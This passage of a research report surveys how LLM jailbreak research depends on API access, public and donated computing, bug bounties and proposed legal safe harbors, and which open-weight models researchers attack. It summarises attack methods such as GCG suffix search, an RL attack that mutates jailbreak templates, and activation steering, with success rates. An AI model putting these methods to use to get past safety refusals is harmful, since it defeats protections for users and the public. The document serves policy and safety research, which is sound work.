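| Token probabilities for chat models | December 2023 | April 2024, by Andriushchenko and colleagues: four months later | None that stopped this attack in the paper's later tests |
| Logit bias together with token probabilities | Before 2024 | March 2024, by Carlini and colleagues | By March 2024, after the researchers had warned OpenAI privately |

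Researchers attacked closed models soon after new forms of access opened, which suggests that access affected the timing of the attacks. Access explains less about where the ideas came from, since random search was several years old and some teams were fine-tuning Llama 2 when others attacked GPT-3.5. The research also continued despite the early restrictions. Researchers used harmless or disguised data when OpenAI blocked harmful training data, and they used transfer attacks and prefilling when Anthropic withheld probabilities. They had used open-weight models from the beginning, partly because they could control the training and afford many more runs, and not mainly to avoid these restrictions.

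Unlike the earlier restrictions, OpenAI's closure removes the service entirely, but it is too recent to show up in much published work. A group starting now can still use Llama or Qwen to study how fine-tuning removes refusals, but not to test whether a company's filter catches harmful training data, because a downloaded model has no such filter.

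## Public and donated computing for attack research

Researchers who attack downloaded models need processors to run them. Some buy or rent processors, and others use machines that a government or nonprofit pays for. The main public program in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened as a pilot in January 2024. The GCG paper had come out nearly six months earlier, and Wallace and colleagues had published their attack on GPT-2 more than four years earlier. NAIRR therefore can't have started gradient attacks, but it could have affected who could continue them and on what scale.

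### What NAIRR lends

NAIRR gives researchers free access to resources from public computing centers and companies. UCR Research Computing's *KB008*, a guide for university staff last updated in February 2026, lists hundreds of A100 and H100 processors, specialized chips from companies such as Cerebras and Groq, and API credits for OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. NAIRR can therefore supply both the hardware for white-box work on open-weight models and the API credits for work on closed ones.

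When the pilot opened, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and social effects, worth up to 1,000 of its standard grants. Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change. Jailbreak research fitted OpenAI's offer but not Anthropic's. Researchers also used the companies' products for very different work. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes a University of Michigan group that used OpenAI's models, along with computing from Microsoft and Nvidia, to look for energy-storage materials.

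Some hardware donations were larger. The cloud company Voltage Park says in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* that it is contributing one million hours on H100 processors, which would cost $4 million at the hypothetical rate of $4 an hour used earlier.

### How NAIRR chose its projects

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", according to the *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*. One of its five example aims was to make models less vulnerable to families of adversarial attacks. Researchers who wanted to develop a jailbreak could apply if they presented it as a step toward a defense, as most jailbreak papers do.

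Applicants had to work in the United States and describe their project in at most three pages. Reviewers considered how well the project matched the theme, whether the team was ready to start, whether the method was feasible, and whether the team needed advanced computing and knew how to use it. The criteria of need and expertise favored experienced groups with large experiments over a student whose attack could run on one processor. Because some machines were at federal facilities, applicants also had to list the citizenship of everyone who needed an account.

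NAIRR expected projects to finish within six months and required all results to be open and publishable. OpenAI's GPT-2 partners, by contrast, had needed the company's written approval to publish. NAIRR also said it would post the title, abstract and lead researcher's name for every project it supported.

In May 2024 the National AI Research Resource pilot awarded computing time to its first 35 projects. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* mentions investigations of language model safety and security, alongside projects on permafrost, aquatic science and agricultural pests. Later calls were broader, and Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* describes one that accepted proposals in any of the pilot's focus areas.

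NAIRR has supported work close to jailbreaking. In March 2026, its home page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *NSF National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, listed a total of more than 670 research projects. The featured projects included one on the security of models that write code and one on backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model during training. Neither project's title refers to jailbreaks. The University of Utah reported an award of 20,000 hours on Delta, a public supercomputer in Illinois, to test ways of compressing language models so that they need less memory. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), which operates Delta, said that Utah doctoral students were using its newer machine, DeltaAI, to check the reliability and robustness of compressed models. Robustness here can mean giving accurate answers after compression, so the project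 may not have involved attacks.

Even a full count of NAIRR's jailbreak projects would understate the role of public machines. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, used Delta through ACCESS, a separate NSF program that allocates time on many of the same computers. They also needed tools for analyzing the models. They found Meta's Llama much easier to interpret than Google's Gemma 2, and attributed this to a Llama tool that other researchers had already trained on chat data. More time on Delta would have given them a comparable tool for Gemma only if they had trained it themselves.

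### NAIRR in late 2026

NAIRR is still a pilot without permanent status, though a bipartisan group of senators has reintroduced a bill to establish it by law. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that on September 1, 2026, NSF announced a center to coordinate the computing, run the national portal and train users. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. By the time of the announcement, NAIRR had supported more than 800 projects and had more than 25 private partners.

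Public computing capacity for researchers is growing. CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine, robotics and energy* describes Nexus, a machine built with $20 million from NSF. At least 90% of its capacity will go to researchers across the country, who apply through ACCESS, and it will also support NAIRR. In November, SambaNova (2026), a chip company, announced that the Texas center would triple its SambaNova system for running already trained models. Such a system suits attacks that send prompts to large open-weight models, but for gradient attacks, researchers would also need permission to run their own code inside the model.

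### A Canadian study of automated attacks

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs the country's public research computers, supplied the computing for *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026). A Canadian government AI safety program funded the work. The researchers, at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, had to train an existing attack many times, changing one part at a time, to learn which parts made it succeed.

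The attack uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns to make choices that earn a reward. It starts from a jailbreak template written by a person. At each step, a small neural network chooses one of five ways to change the template, such as shortening or rephrasing it, and a helper model without safety training makes the change. The program then inserts harmful questions into the template, sends them to the target model, and compares each reply $o$ with a reference answer $y$ from a Vicuna model without safety training. The comparison is

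$$\text{sim}(y, o) = \frac{\phi(y)^\top \phi(o)}{\|\phi(y)\|\,\|\phi(o)\|},$$

where $\phi$ converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The more alike the two texts are in meaning, the closer the result is to 1.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues compared two rewards. A sparse reward counts only replies that score above 0.7 and contain no refusal phrase. A dense reward rises with the similarity itself, so a failed attempt can still show progress, much as token probabilities do in random search. They ran each version five times from different random starting points. The table gives average success rates:

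| Target model | Unchanged requests | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny Aya (3B) | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

The results are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests, which lists dense rewards and longer attack sequences as the main causes of success. The dense reward did better on the two Llama models and worse on the other two, but it did better in every test where the researchers added a safeguard model to screen prompts and replies. Longer sequences helped against Llama, hurt against Qwen and made little difference against Tiny Aya. Doubling the number of possible changes to the template made the attack less effective on every target, at least with the training time available.

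The success rates are also a loose measure of harm. A reply counts as a success if it resembles the reference answer and contains no refusal phrase, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge that some reference answers may be refusals, which would inflate the rates. The one successful jailbreak they print responds to a question about children's access to guns, mostly with firearm safety advice for parents. They did not use a language model as a judge because other research had found such judges unreliable on attacked models.

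This project ran five runs of an experiment on modest hardware, two L40S processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each. The largest combination of target, safeguard, helper and text-comparison models had about 17 billion parameters, or 34 gigabytes of weights. The main constraint was time, because each training step with safeguards in place required so much computation that the researchers stopped after 10,000 steps.

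The same experiments would have been expensive on a commercial API. Comparing both rewards on four targets with four safeguards, five times each, takes 160 runs. If each step sent only one prompt to a closed model at the yardstick price of 1.2 cents, a 10,000-step run would cost $120 and all 160 runs $19,200. Borrowed processors made it practical to repeat the attack often enough to study its parts.

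Mohammedalamen and colleagues give a different reason for attacking only open-weight models: they wanted to limit misuse. The choice also suited the computing they had. They left successful prompts out of the main results and describe tests on closed models as a critical next step.

Britain's equivalent, the AI Research Resource, gives UK researchers time on public supercomputers, including Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. Isambard-AI has more than 5,000 Nvidia processors. It opened fully in July 2025, two years after GCG, so like NAIRR it came too late to explain the first wave of gradient attacks.

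### The Center for AI Safety and HarmBench

The donated computing in that first wave came from a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, which in 2023 opened a free cluster of 256 A100 processors for safety researchers. Zou and colleagues, one of whom worked at the center, thanked it for the computing behind many of the experiments in the GCG paper.

GCG could probably have appeared without this help. Even the shared suffix for 25 requests and two Vicuna models needed at most 50 times as many evaluations as a suffix for one request, or about 90 hours on a single A100, which a well-equipped university laboratory could manage. The cluster helped more by letting the researchers compare more models, requests and rival methods.

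The need for such comparisons led to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). Earlier papers had tested their attacks on different requests and counted success in different ways, so nobody could tell which attack was strongest. HarmBench ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. It had 510 harmful requests, 400 with only text and 110 with images. Hughes and colleagues took their 159 requests from it, as did Arditi and colleagues.

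Two of HarmBench's findings depended on this breadth. No attack worked against every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, which a study of one attack on two or three models could not have established. Larger models were also no more robust than smaller ones from the same family, which the researchers tested by attacking versions with 70 billion parameters as well as 7 billion. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the reply length they allowed could change the measured success rate by up to 30%, so they used the same length for every test.

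Several HarmBench authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, including its director, Dan Hendrycks, so the center's cluster is the most likely source of most of the computing. Through HarmBench, the center also helped set the standard that later academics followed. For closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, however, HarmBench had to use attacks that only send prompts, or suffixes computed on other models.

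### How much computing an attack study needs

Many studies need far less computing power. *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) used five 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs for an attack that works with a model's internal activations, and its models included the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat.

A group without its own cluster can run short of computing at an awkward point in its research. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) examined whether different jailbreaks work through the same internal mechanism. Two of the three researchers worked in Munich and the third at Anthropic. They compared 25 types of jailbreak on four open-weight chat models, using 352 harmful requests. For each type, they averaged the difference between the model's activations with and without the jailbreak to get a "jailbreak vector". They then subtracted one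 type's vector from the activations while the model answered requests that used another type.

The test was informative only for jailbreaks that had worked. GCG succeeded on 86% of requests with each of the two Vicuna models and 59% with Qwen1.5-14B, but only 13% with MosaicML's MPT-7B. Ball and colleagues say that limited computing kept them from optimizing the suffixes further. They left GCG out of the main analysis for MPT and judged that even 13% was an overestimate.

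The loss to the study was small. On the other three models, subtracting the GCG vector stopped every previously successful jailbreak in the test sets, while subtracting a random vector of the same size left 57% to 66% of them working. Vectors from ordinary, readable jailbreaks also worked against GCG's nonsense suffixes, which suggests a shared mechanism. The researchers had enough computing to show this, but not to show whether it held for GCG on MPT.

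The following estimates use Chao and colleagues' figure of 1.8 hours per GCG suffix and the hypothetical $2 an hour for an A100. They show how much time such work needs compared with a public award:

| Work or award | Processor hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| One GCG suffix for one request | 1.8 | $3.60 |
| A full GCG run for each of Ball and colleagues' 352 requests on MPT | 634 | $1,267 |
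| The main searches by Meade and colleagues, at most | 864 | $1,728 |
| GCG for HarmBench's 400 text requests on ten models of about 7 billion parameters | 7,200 | $14,400 |
| A NAIRR award on Delta to a computer vision researcher, reported by NYU Tandon | 50,000 | $100,000 |

These figures are rough, since processors differ in speed and memory and larger models take longer. But they suggest that a single large NAIRR award could cover the GCG part of a HarmBench-sized study several times over, and that the work Ball and colleagues lacked the resources to do would have used little more than 1% of such an award. A shortage of this size delays a paper or narrows its scope, and a modest grant may be enough to fix it.

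Large allocations also require people who can use them. Hughes and colleagues thanked two staff members at FAR AI for help with computing operations. In its first call, NAIRR asked applicants how much support they would need from the computing centers' staff.

Public computing mainly expanded this research. The basic attacks came first and ran on one or a few processors, and most national programs opened or grew afterward. Donated computing arguably did more to shape the field's direction, because the Center for AI Safety supported GCG from the beginning and then helped produce the benchmark. Still, GCG depended more on having a downloadable model that refused requests than on having a cluster.

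### Remote access to a model's internals

A university that can't run the largest open-weight models can still study their activations through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an NSF-funded service led by Northeastern University. NDIF keeps models loaded on its own servers, where many researchers can share one copy. From a laptop, a researcher can submit a short program that specifies which activations to read or change, and NDIF runs it inside the model and returns the results.

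Shared hosting matters most for models such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which NDIF has hosted. Its weights take up 810 gigabytes, more than ten 80-gigabyte processors can hold. Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal directions in models of up to 72 billion parameters. With a service like NDIF, a small laboratory could try the same measurement on a model more than five times as large. A GCG search would put a much heavier load on a shared machine because it runs the model many thousands of times.

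NDIF gives users access to a model's internals, as downloading the model would, but their work runs on somebody else's computer, where the operator can see their jobs and close their accounts. Jailbreak researchers who use it are therefore subject to some of the outside control that downloading had removed, although the operator is a university rather than the company whose model they are attacking.

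The developer of a closed model could technically offer the same arrangement by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting approved researchers read activations or compute gradients there. NDIF can't do this on its own, because it can load only the models whose weights it has. NAIRR's API credits don't give access to a model's internals either. A proposal for NAIRR to vet researchers who test closed models would give them permission to attack the models, but not access to the internals. An academic with 50,000 hours on Delta can therefore run GCG on Llama thousands of times but can't compute gradients for Claude.

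## Account suspensions and the proposal for a safe harbor

API credits and borrowed processors support research, but they don't give researchers permission to attack a company's model. Researchers who use an API agree to the developer's usage policy, which a jailbreak study usually breaks on purpose.

### Research that breaks the funder's rules

A company's usage policy is part of its terms of service, its contract with customers. If a customer breaks the policy, the company can close the account or sue. Usage policies typically prohibit requests for many kinds of harmful text, including some that would be legal to write.

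OpenAI wants its Researcher Access Program to support red teaming, among other topics, but tells applicants that "researchers are still bound to our Usage Policies". Safety researchers who receive a warning or suspension can appeal through the company's help center if they believe OpenAI made a mistake. A jailbreak researcher has a weaker case than someone whose harmless prompts triggered a filter, because the researcher's account did generate prohibited text and OpenAI may have applied its rules correctly.

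In March 2026 Anthropic addressed the problem in its guidance for applicants. A section on how researchers can keep their accounts from being flagged during jailbreak work states that participants "are not exempt from our Usage Policy". Anthropic's staff act when an organization's rate of violations reaches a threshold, which the guidance does not specify. An ordinary customer can send an occasional harmful prompt without reaching such a threshold, but nearly every prompt in a jailbreak study is a violation. Every call that Yong and colleagues made to GPT-4 contained a harmful request in some form. A similar study of Claude would have a violation rate close to 100% if Anthropic's software recognized harmful requests in Zulu.

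Anthropic also recommends that research programs with many members share a single account. Because Anthropic counts violations by organization, one jailbreak project could cause colleagues on unrelated projects to lose access.

Jailbreak researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process, and if it succeeds, Anthropic labels the account as exempt. A collaboration like *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which has three Anthropic employees among its authors, could qualify. Everyone else can apply to Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

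The terms of that bounty fit academic work poorly. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers accepted participants free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its current filters, and up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, 35 times the standard research grant. Anthropic wants a single technique that gets detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats, and it shares those questions only with participants. A study that compared many attacks on many kinds of request, as HarmBench did, would fall mostly outside this scope.

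Participants must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. Without Anthropic's express consent, they can't reveal a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it, or say which models they tested. Anthropic's summary of its terms doesn't limit the company's reasons for refusing consent, whereas OpenAI could refuse its GPT-2 partners only on safety grounds. A doctoral student who needs publications would take a considerable risk by doing this work through the bounty.

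### What researchers reported in 2024

The best-known complaint about these rules is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. Longpre and 22 colleagues from universities and nonprofits wrote the paper, and several of them had worked on attacks described earlier, including Yong on low-resource languages and Chao and Robey on PAIR.

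Their evidence came from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues who tested AI systems. They acknowledge that this sample is skewed because it leaves out people who chose other work, had no access to the companies' models or gave up for fear of legal trouble. The discussions therefore can't show how many researchers the rules deterred, and they may overstate how often those who carried on had problems, since people with a grievance have more reason to talk about it.

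Longpre and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' identities. They describe one case, that of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author, who tested whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. Suspended researchers can lose hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees, and can't easily open new accounts if the company has blocked their credit cards and email addresses.

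Southen's case shows that a company will suspend somebody for unwelcome findings, but it concerned copyright and images, so it is weak evidence of how often developers of language models suspend jailbreak researchers. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Several of them had already published attacks on OpenAI's models, so the rules had not stopped them, though they may have affected other people.

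The discussions suggest that the rules made researchers more cautious. Many waited to see what happened to the first people who tried something, then did similar work. Some had reason to choose mild attacks that produce text over attacks that produce disturbing images or misuse a model's tools. Researchers also didn't know whether to publish their prompts, only their methods, or neither, and some shared results only with close contacts. Fear of suspension was one reason to prefer Llama 2, which researchers could attack on their own machines. Finished papers wouldn't show this caution, so it is hard to distinguish from ordinary habit. For example, a researcher may copy an earlier study's design out of caution or to get comparable results.

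Longpre and colleagues also accused the companies of favoritism. They reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped researchers get into its programs, while applicants without connections might never hear back. They acknowledged that a backlog of applications could explain part of this. Their evidence was weak because they had no acceptance rates to test the impression against. Anthropic's 2026 guidance gives the charge more support, because it requires a researcher who wants an exemption to have a collaborator on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic says it can't exempt everyone because the credit program is free and receives so many applications.

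### How seven companies treated outside testing

Longpre and colleagues compared the published rules of seven companies in early 2024. All seven had a usage policy, but they differed in how much they told customers about enforcement:

| Company | Safe harbor | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users some justification | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research; academic model safety research added in January 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
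| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its own discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security research, at its own discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No formal one, but its usage policy allowed adversarial attacks | No | No | No |

Security research in this table means looking for conventional flaws, such as a way into another customer's account. Companies had for years protected people who reported such flaws, because they wanted to learn about them before criminals did. Those protections didn't cover jailbreaks, which usually involve getting a prohibited answer through normal use of an ordinary account, without a break-in.

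Cohere came closest to permitting jailbreak research outright. It allowed deliberate stress testing and adversarial attacks through its API if researchers reported any prohibited output immediately and used that output only to document the attack. Meta could withdraw a researcher's right to use Llama 2 but could not take back a copy the researcher had already downloaded.

### The legal and technical proposals

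Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two separate promises, because a researcher whom nobody sues can still lose an account.

The legal promise mainly concerns two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue people who get around technical controls on access to copyrighted material. It is unclear how either law applies to a jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues cite no case in which an AI developer sued an academic over one, and most of their examples of legal threats come from computer security and social media research. In their closest example, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI alleged in response that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

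Under the proposal, a company would treat good-faith research as authorized, make no copyright claim over circumvention, and waive any terms of service that prohibited the work. If a third party sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research had been done in good faith. In return, researchers would test only the systems covered, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that the company must not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta both reserved that discretion, so researchers testing their models had to trust the judgment of a company that their findings might embarrass.

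A company can waive only its own claims, so prosecutors can still bring criminal charges. Some countries make it a crime to generate certain images, whatever the purpose. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, and Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to give similar guidance on testing AI.

Under the technical promise, companies would make reasonable efforts not to penalize the accounts of good-faith researchers, offer an appeal, and restore accounts suspended by mistake. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to identify these researchers.

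Under one proposal, companies would let universities, nonprofits or NAIRR decide who gets access. Each organization would receive its own API keys, authorize its own researchers and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Companies could still undermine the arrangement by choosing only a few partners or leaving out their critics.

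In the other, researchers would register each project with the company in advance, giving their names, affiliation, API key, timetable and the prohibited topics they planned to test. If the company's software later flagged the account, staff would look for a registration. If they found none, they could suspend the account as usual. Otherwise, they would check that the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, that the violations matched the plan, and that the researcher had followed the rules on disclosure. A researcher who was suspended anyway could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days.

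### Whether malicious users could claim the protection

The obvious objection to a safe harbor is that criminals would claim to be researchers. For example, someone who jailbroke a model to get instructions for a weapon could, if caught, say they were testing it.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, which a court or reviewer would judge afterward. Someone who never reported the flaw, or who used the model's answer to hurt somebody, would have broken the conditions and could still be sued. Longpre and colleagues draw on an earlier proposal for social media research, in which Abdo and colleagues argued that this kind of safe harbor does not increase misuse.

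Judging a user's honesty after the fact works well for the legal promise, since a lawsuit comes after the event anyway. It works less well for account suspensions, which are partly meant to prevent the next harmful answer. If a company waits to learn whether the user was honest, a malicious user may already have what they wanted. For accounts, the proposal therefore depends on vetting people or registering projects beforehand.

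Vetting that requires affiliation with a recognized institution would favor established academics and could exclude independent testers. Southen, whose suspensions are the paper's main example, was working as an artist and might not have qualified. Longpre and colleagues hoped that a broad network of universities and nonprofits would reduce this problem. They also acknowledged that they had written the proposal for American law, and that it needed more engagement with counterarguments and more evidence about its effect on misuse.

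The 90-day rule also raises a difficulty, because the company may not be able to fix the flaw in that time. OpenAI says in its security bug bounty rules that safety problems in models "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A researcher might wait 90 days and then publish an attack that still works, as Zhan and colleagues' attack on GPT-4 did for a time after they reported it.

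### OpenAI's change and the commitments that followed

OpenAI revised its safe harbor in late January 2024, after seeing an early draft of the proposal. It added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to the protected activities. Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any of the seven companies had come to a full legal safe harbor, though they found its scope ambiguous. They emailed OpenAI to ask which research was exempt from its usage policy but received no answer.

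The ambiguity remains in a later version of OpenAI's bug bounty rules. OpenAI promises safe harbor for "model issues research" that follows the rules, which limit testing to systems within the program's scope. But the rules also place jailbreaks "strictly out of scope" and direct reports of them to a separate form. The most likely reading is that OpenAI won't pay for jailbreaks but won't sue over them. OpenAI also says these rules override its other agreements if they conflict, which seems to favor researchers, but its credit program still binds recipients to the usage policies. Even after reading these documents, a university lawyer could be unsure whether a suspended student had a right to the account.

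The proposal had wide support among researchers. More than 350 people signed an open letter in favor of it, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). Companies were slower to change their policies. Stanford HAI's later policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, again assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection.

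Anthropic kept the conditions that Longpre and colleagues had criticized. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, the company promises not to sue people who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow its rules. The policy excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of Anthropic's models. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email but does not promise legal protection to the people who do this work. It seems to have moved further on appeals. Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process at the company in 2024, but the *Safeguards* section of its help center now lists articles on warnings and appeals and on exceptions to the usage policy.

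In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second bounty, for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for attacks that hijack an AI agent and make it leak a user's data, if they work at least half the time, but it again excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for jailbreaks on subjects such as biological risk. Participants in its biological bounty, which has covered GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, must apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement, as Anthropic also requires. Both companies therefore pay for some jailbreak research, but on topics they choose and under confidentiality terms.

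The fullest version of the legal promise came from HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, rather than from an AI company. In January 2026 it published a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). An organization that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorized, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. This closely matches the legal half of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne doesn't mention account suspensions in its announcement, though they were the more common problem in the researchers' reports. The safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting organization owns or controls, so a company that builds its product on somebody else's model can't authorize attacks on the model itself.

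HackerOne also treats good faith differently from Anthropic. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, if the two sides disagree about whether security research was in good faith, they should look to common practice in the field. This gives researchers an outside standard to cite, but not the independent judgment that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

Adoption is voluntary, and the leading developers' position is unclear. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, so it could adopt the AI safe harbor. In May 2026, Anthropic closed its old disclosure program on HackerOne and moved reports to a new one. The old program's record listed the company's general security safe harbor but not the AI version, and the new program's terms may differ. OpenAI runs its security bounty through Bugcrowd. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI and Anthropic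 have generally kept tighter control of outside testing, and neither responded to its request for comment. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's 2022 policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, so the gap in criminal law that Longpre and colleagues identified remained.

### Outside evaluators in Europe's Code of Practice

European rules instead make developers responsible for arranging outside tests. In July 2025, independent experts appointed by the European Commission completed its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the Commission says are few in number.

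Appendix 3.5 of that chapter requires companies that sign the code to have independent external evaluators test their models. According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can claim an exemption by showing either that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, judged partly by comparable benchmark results, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator.

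This requirement goes further than a safe harbor in one respect, because a company that signs has to find someone to do the testing instead of merely tolerating it. But it covers only evaluators the company appoints, so it doesn't entitle an academic who has thought of a new attack to try it on a model. Most jailbreak papers from 2023 began with such an idea, including the one by Yong and colleagues, who tried Zulu without being asked to by any developer.

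Appointed evaluators may need legal protection too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, cites the 2024 proposal and suggests writing a safe harbor into the contract between developer and evaluator. The contract would specify which tests are protected and when the protection ends. The paper argues that evaluators who fear liability may otherwise narrow their tests or soften their conclusions, much as Longpre and colleagues had said of academics. A contract can settle in advance most of what the 2024 proposal left to later judgment, including who counts as a researcher and what they may do, but it protects only people the developer has agreed to contract with.

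## Why Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen became the usual targets

Companies' rules for their closed models give researchers one reason to attack downloaded models instead, but those rules don't explain why so many researchers download the same few models, two of which date from 2023.

### Model choice across all research

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) provides the best available data on which language models researchers use. Dunivin searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of models. Some names, such as Llama and Gemini, have other meanings, so a trained classifier discarded matches that didn't refer to a model. A second classifier separated papers whose authors had used a model from papers that only mentioned one. A third removed disclosures of AI use for tasks such as preparing the manuscript. This left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026.

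The classifiers make some mistakes. In testing, the one that detects use agreed with the reference labels on 89% of passages. Another language model wrote those labels, and Dunivin checked its work against 150 hand-labeled passages.

These figures cover all research that uses language models, and Dunivin didn't count jailbreak papers separately. Jailbreak researchers may have different preferences, since someone trying to break GPT has different needs from someone using it to sort survey answers.

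Dunivin divided the papers into those that used one family of models and those that used several. The single-family papers are better evidence of preference, because a paper that compares models will usually include both open and closed ones. The table gives the share of papers in each group that used a family in the first half of 2026:

| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
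|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI, closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen (Alibaba, mostly open-weight) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta, open-weight) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini (Google, closed) | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude (Anthropic, closed) | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek (open-weight) | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI, open-weight) | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

GPT appeared in 80.9% of single-family papers in 2023, and Qwen took much of the share it later lost. Llama reached 12.0% of single-family papers in 2025 and then declined. Its share of multi-family papers has also fallen, from 58.7% in 2024. OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, and Dunivin expects GPT-OSS's share to grow because published papers lag behind model releases.

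Dunivin also tested whether researchers in China choose differently, using 48,129 single-family papers for which the country of the first or last author was known. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that the odds of using an open-weight model were 2.23 times as high for papers from Chinese institutions as for papers with no visible link to China. If a paper with no such link had a 25% chance of using an open-weight model, a similar paper from a Chinese institution would have a chance of about 43%.

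Papers from Chinese institutions used open-weight models more often because they used more Chinese ones. Dunivin estimates that in 2026, 37.1% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no link to China. Other open-weight models, such as Llama, were used in 15.0% of the Chinese papers and 18.5% of those with no link to China. The estimates are missing a lot of data, since Dunivin could identify a country for 77% of all single-family papers but only 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

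### Which models jailbreak papers attack

Two large reviews of jailbreak research come close to providing a count of target models, but neither was designed to count them. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nearly 90 papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and sorted them by how the researchers judged whether an attack had succeeded. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks from their papers and checked each one on one of its original targets.

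Of those 30 targets, 29 were closed GPT models and one was Claude. Fang and colleagues picked the newest GPT model in each paper's main results and left out white-box attacks, so the count doesn't mean that researchers rarely attack open-weight models. It does show that researchers who invent prompt-only attacks usually test them on at least one closed model.

The next table lists the targets of 13 papers as an illustration, since the papers were not drawn at random. Earlier sections described six of them. Five others, all from 2025, are *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts*, *Graph of Attacks*, *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion*, *Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* and *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*. The last two, from October 2026, are *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, and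 *Diagnose Before You Refine*, by Tan, Hsu and colleagues.

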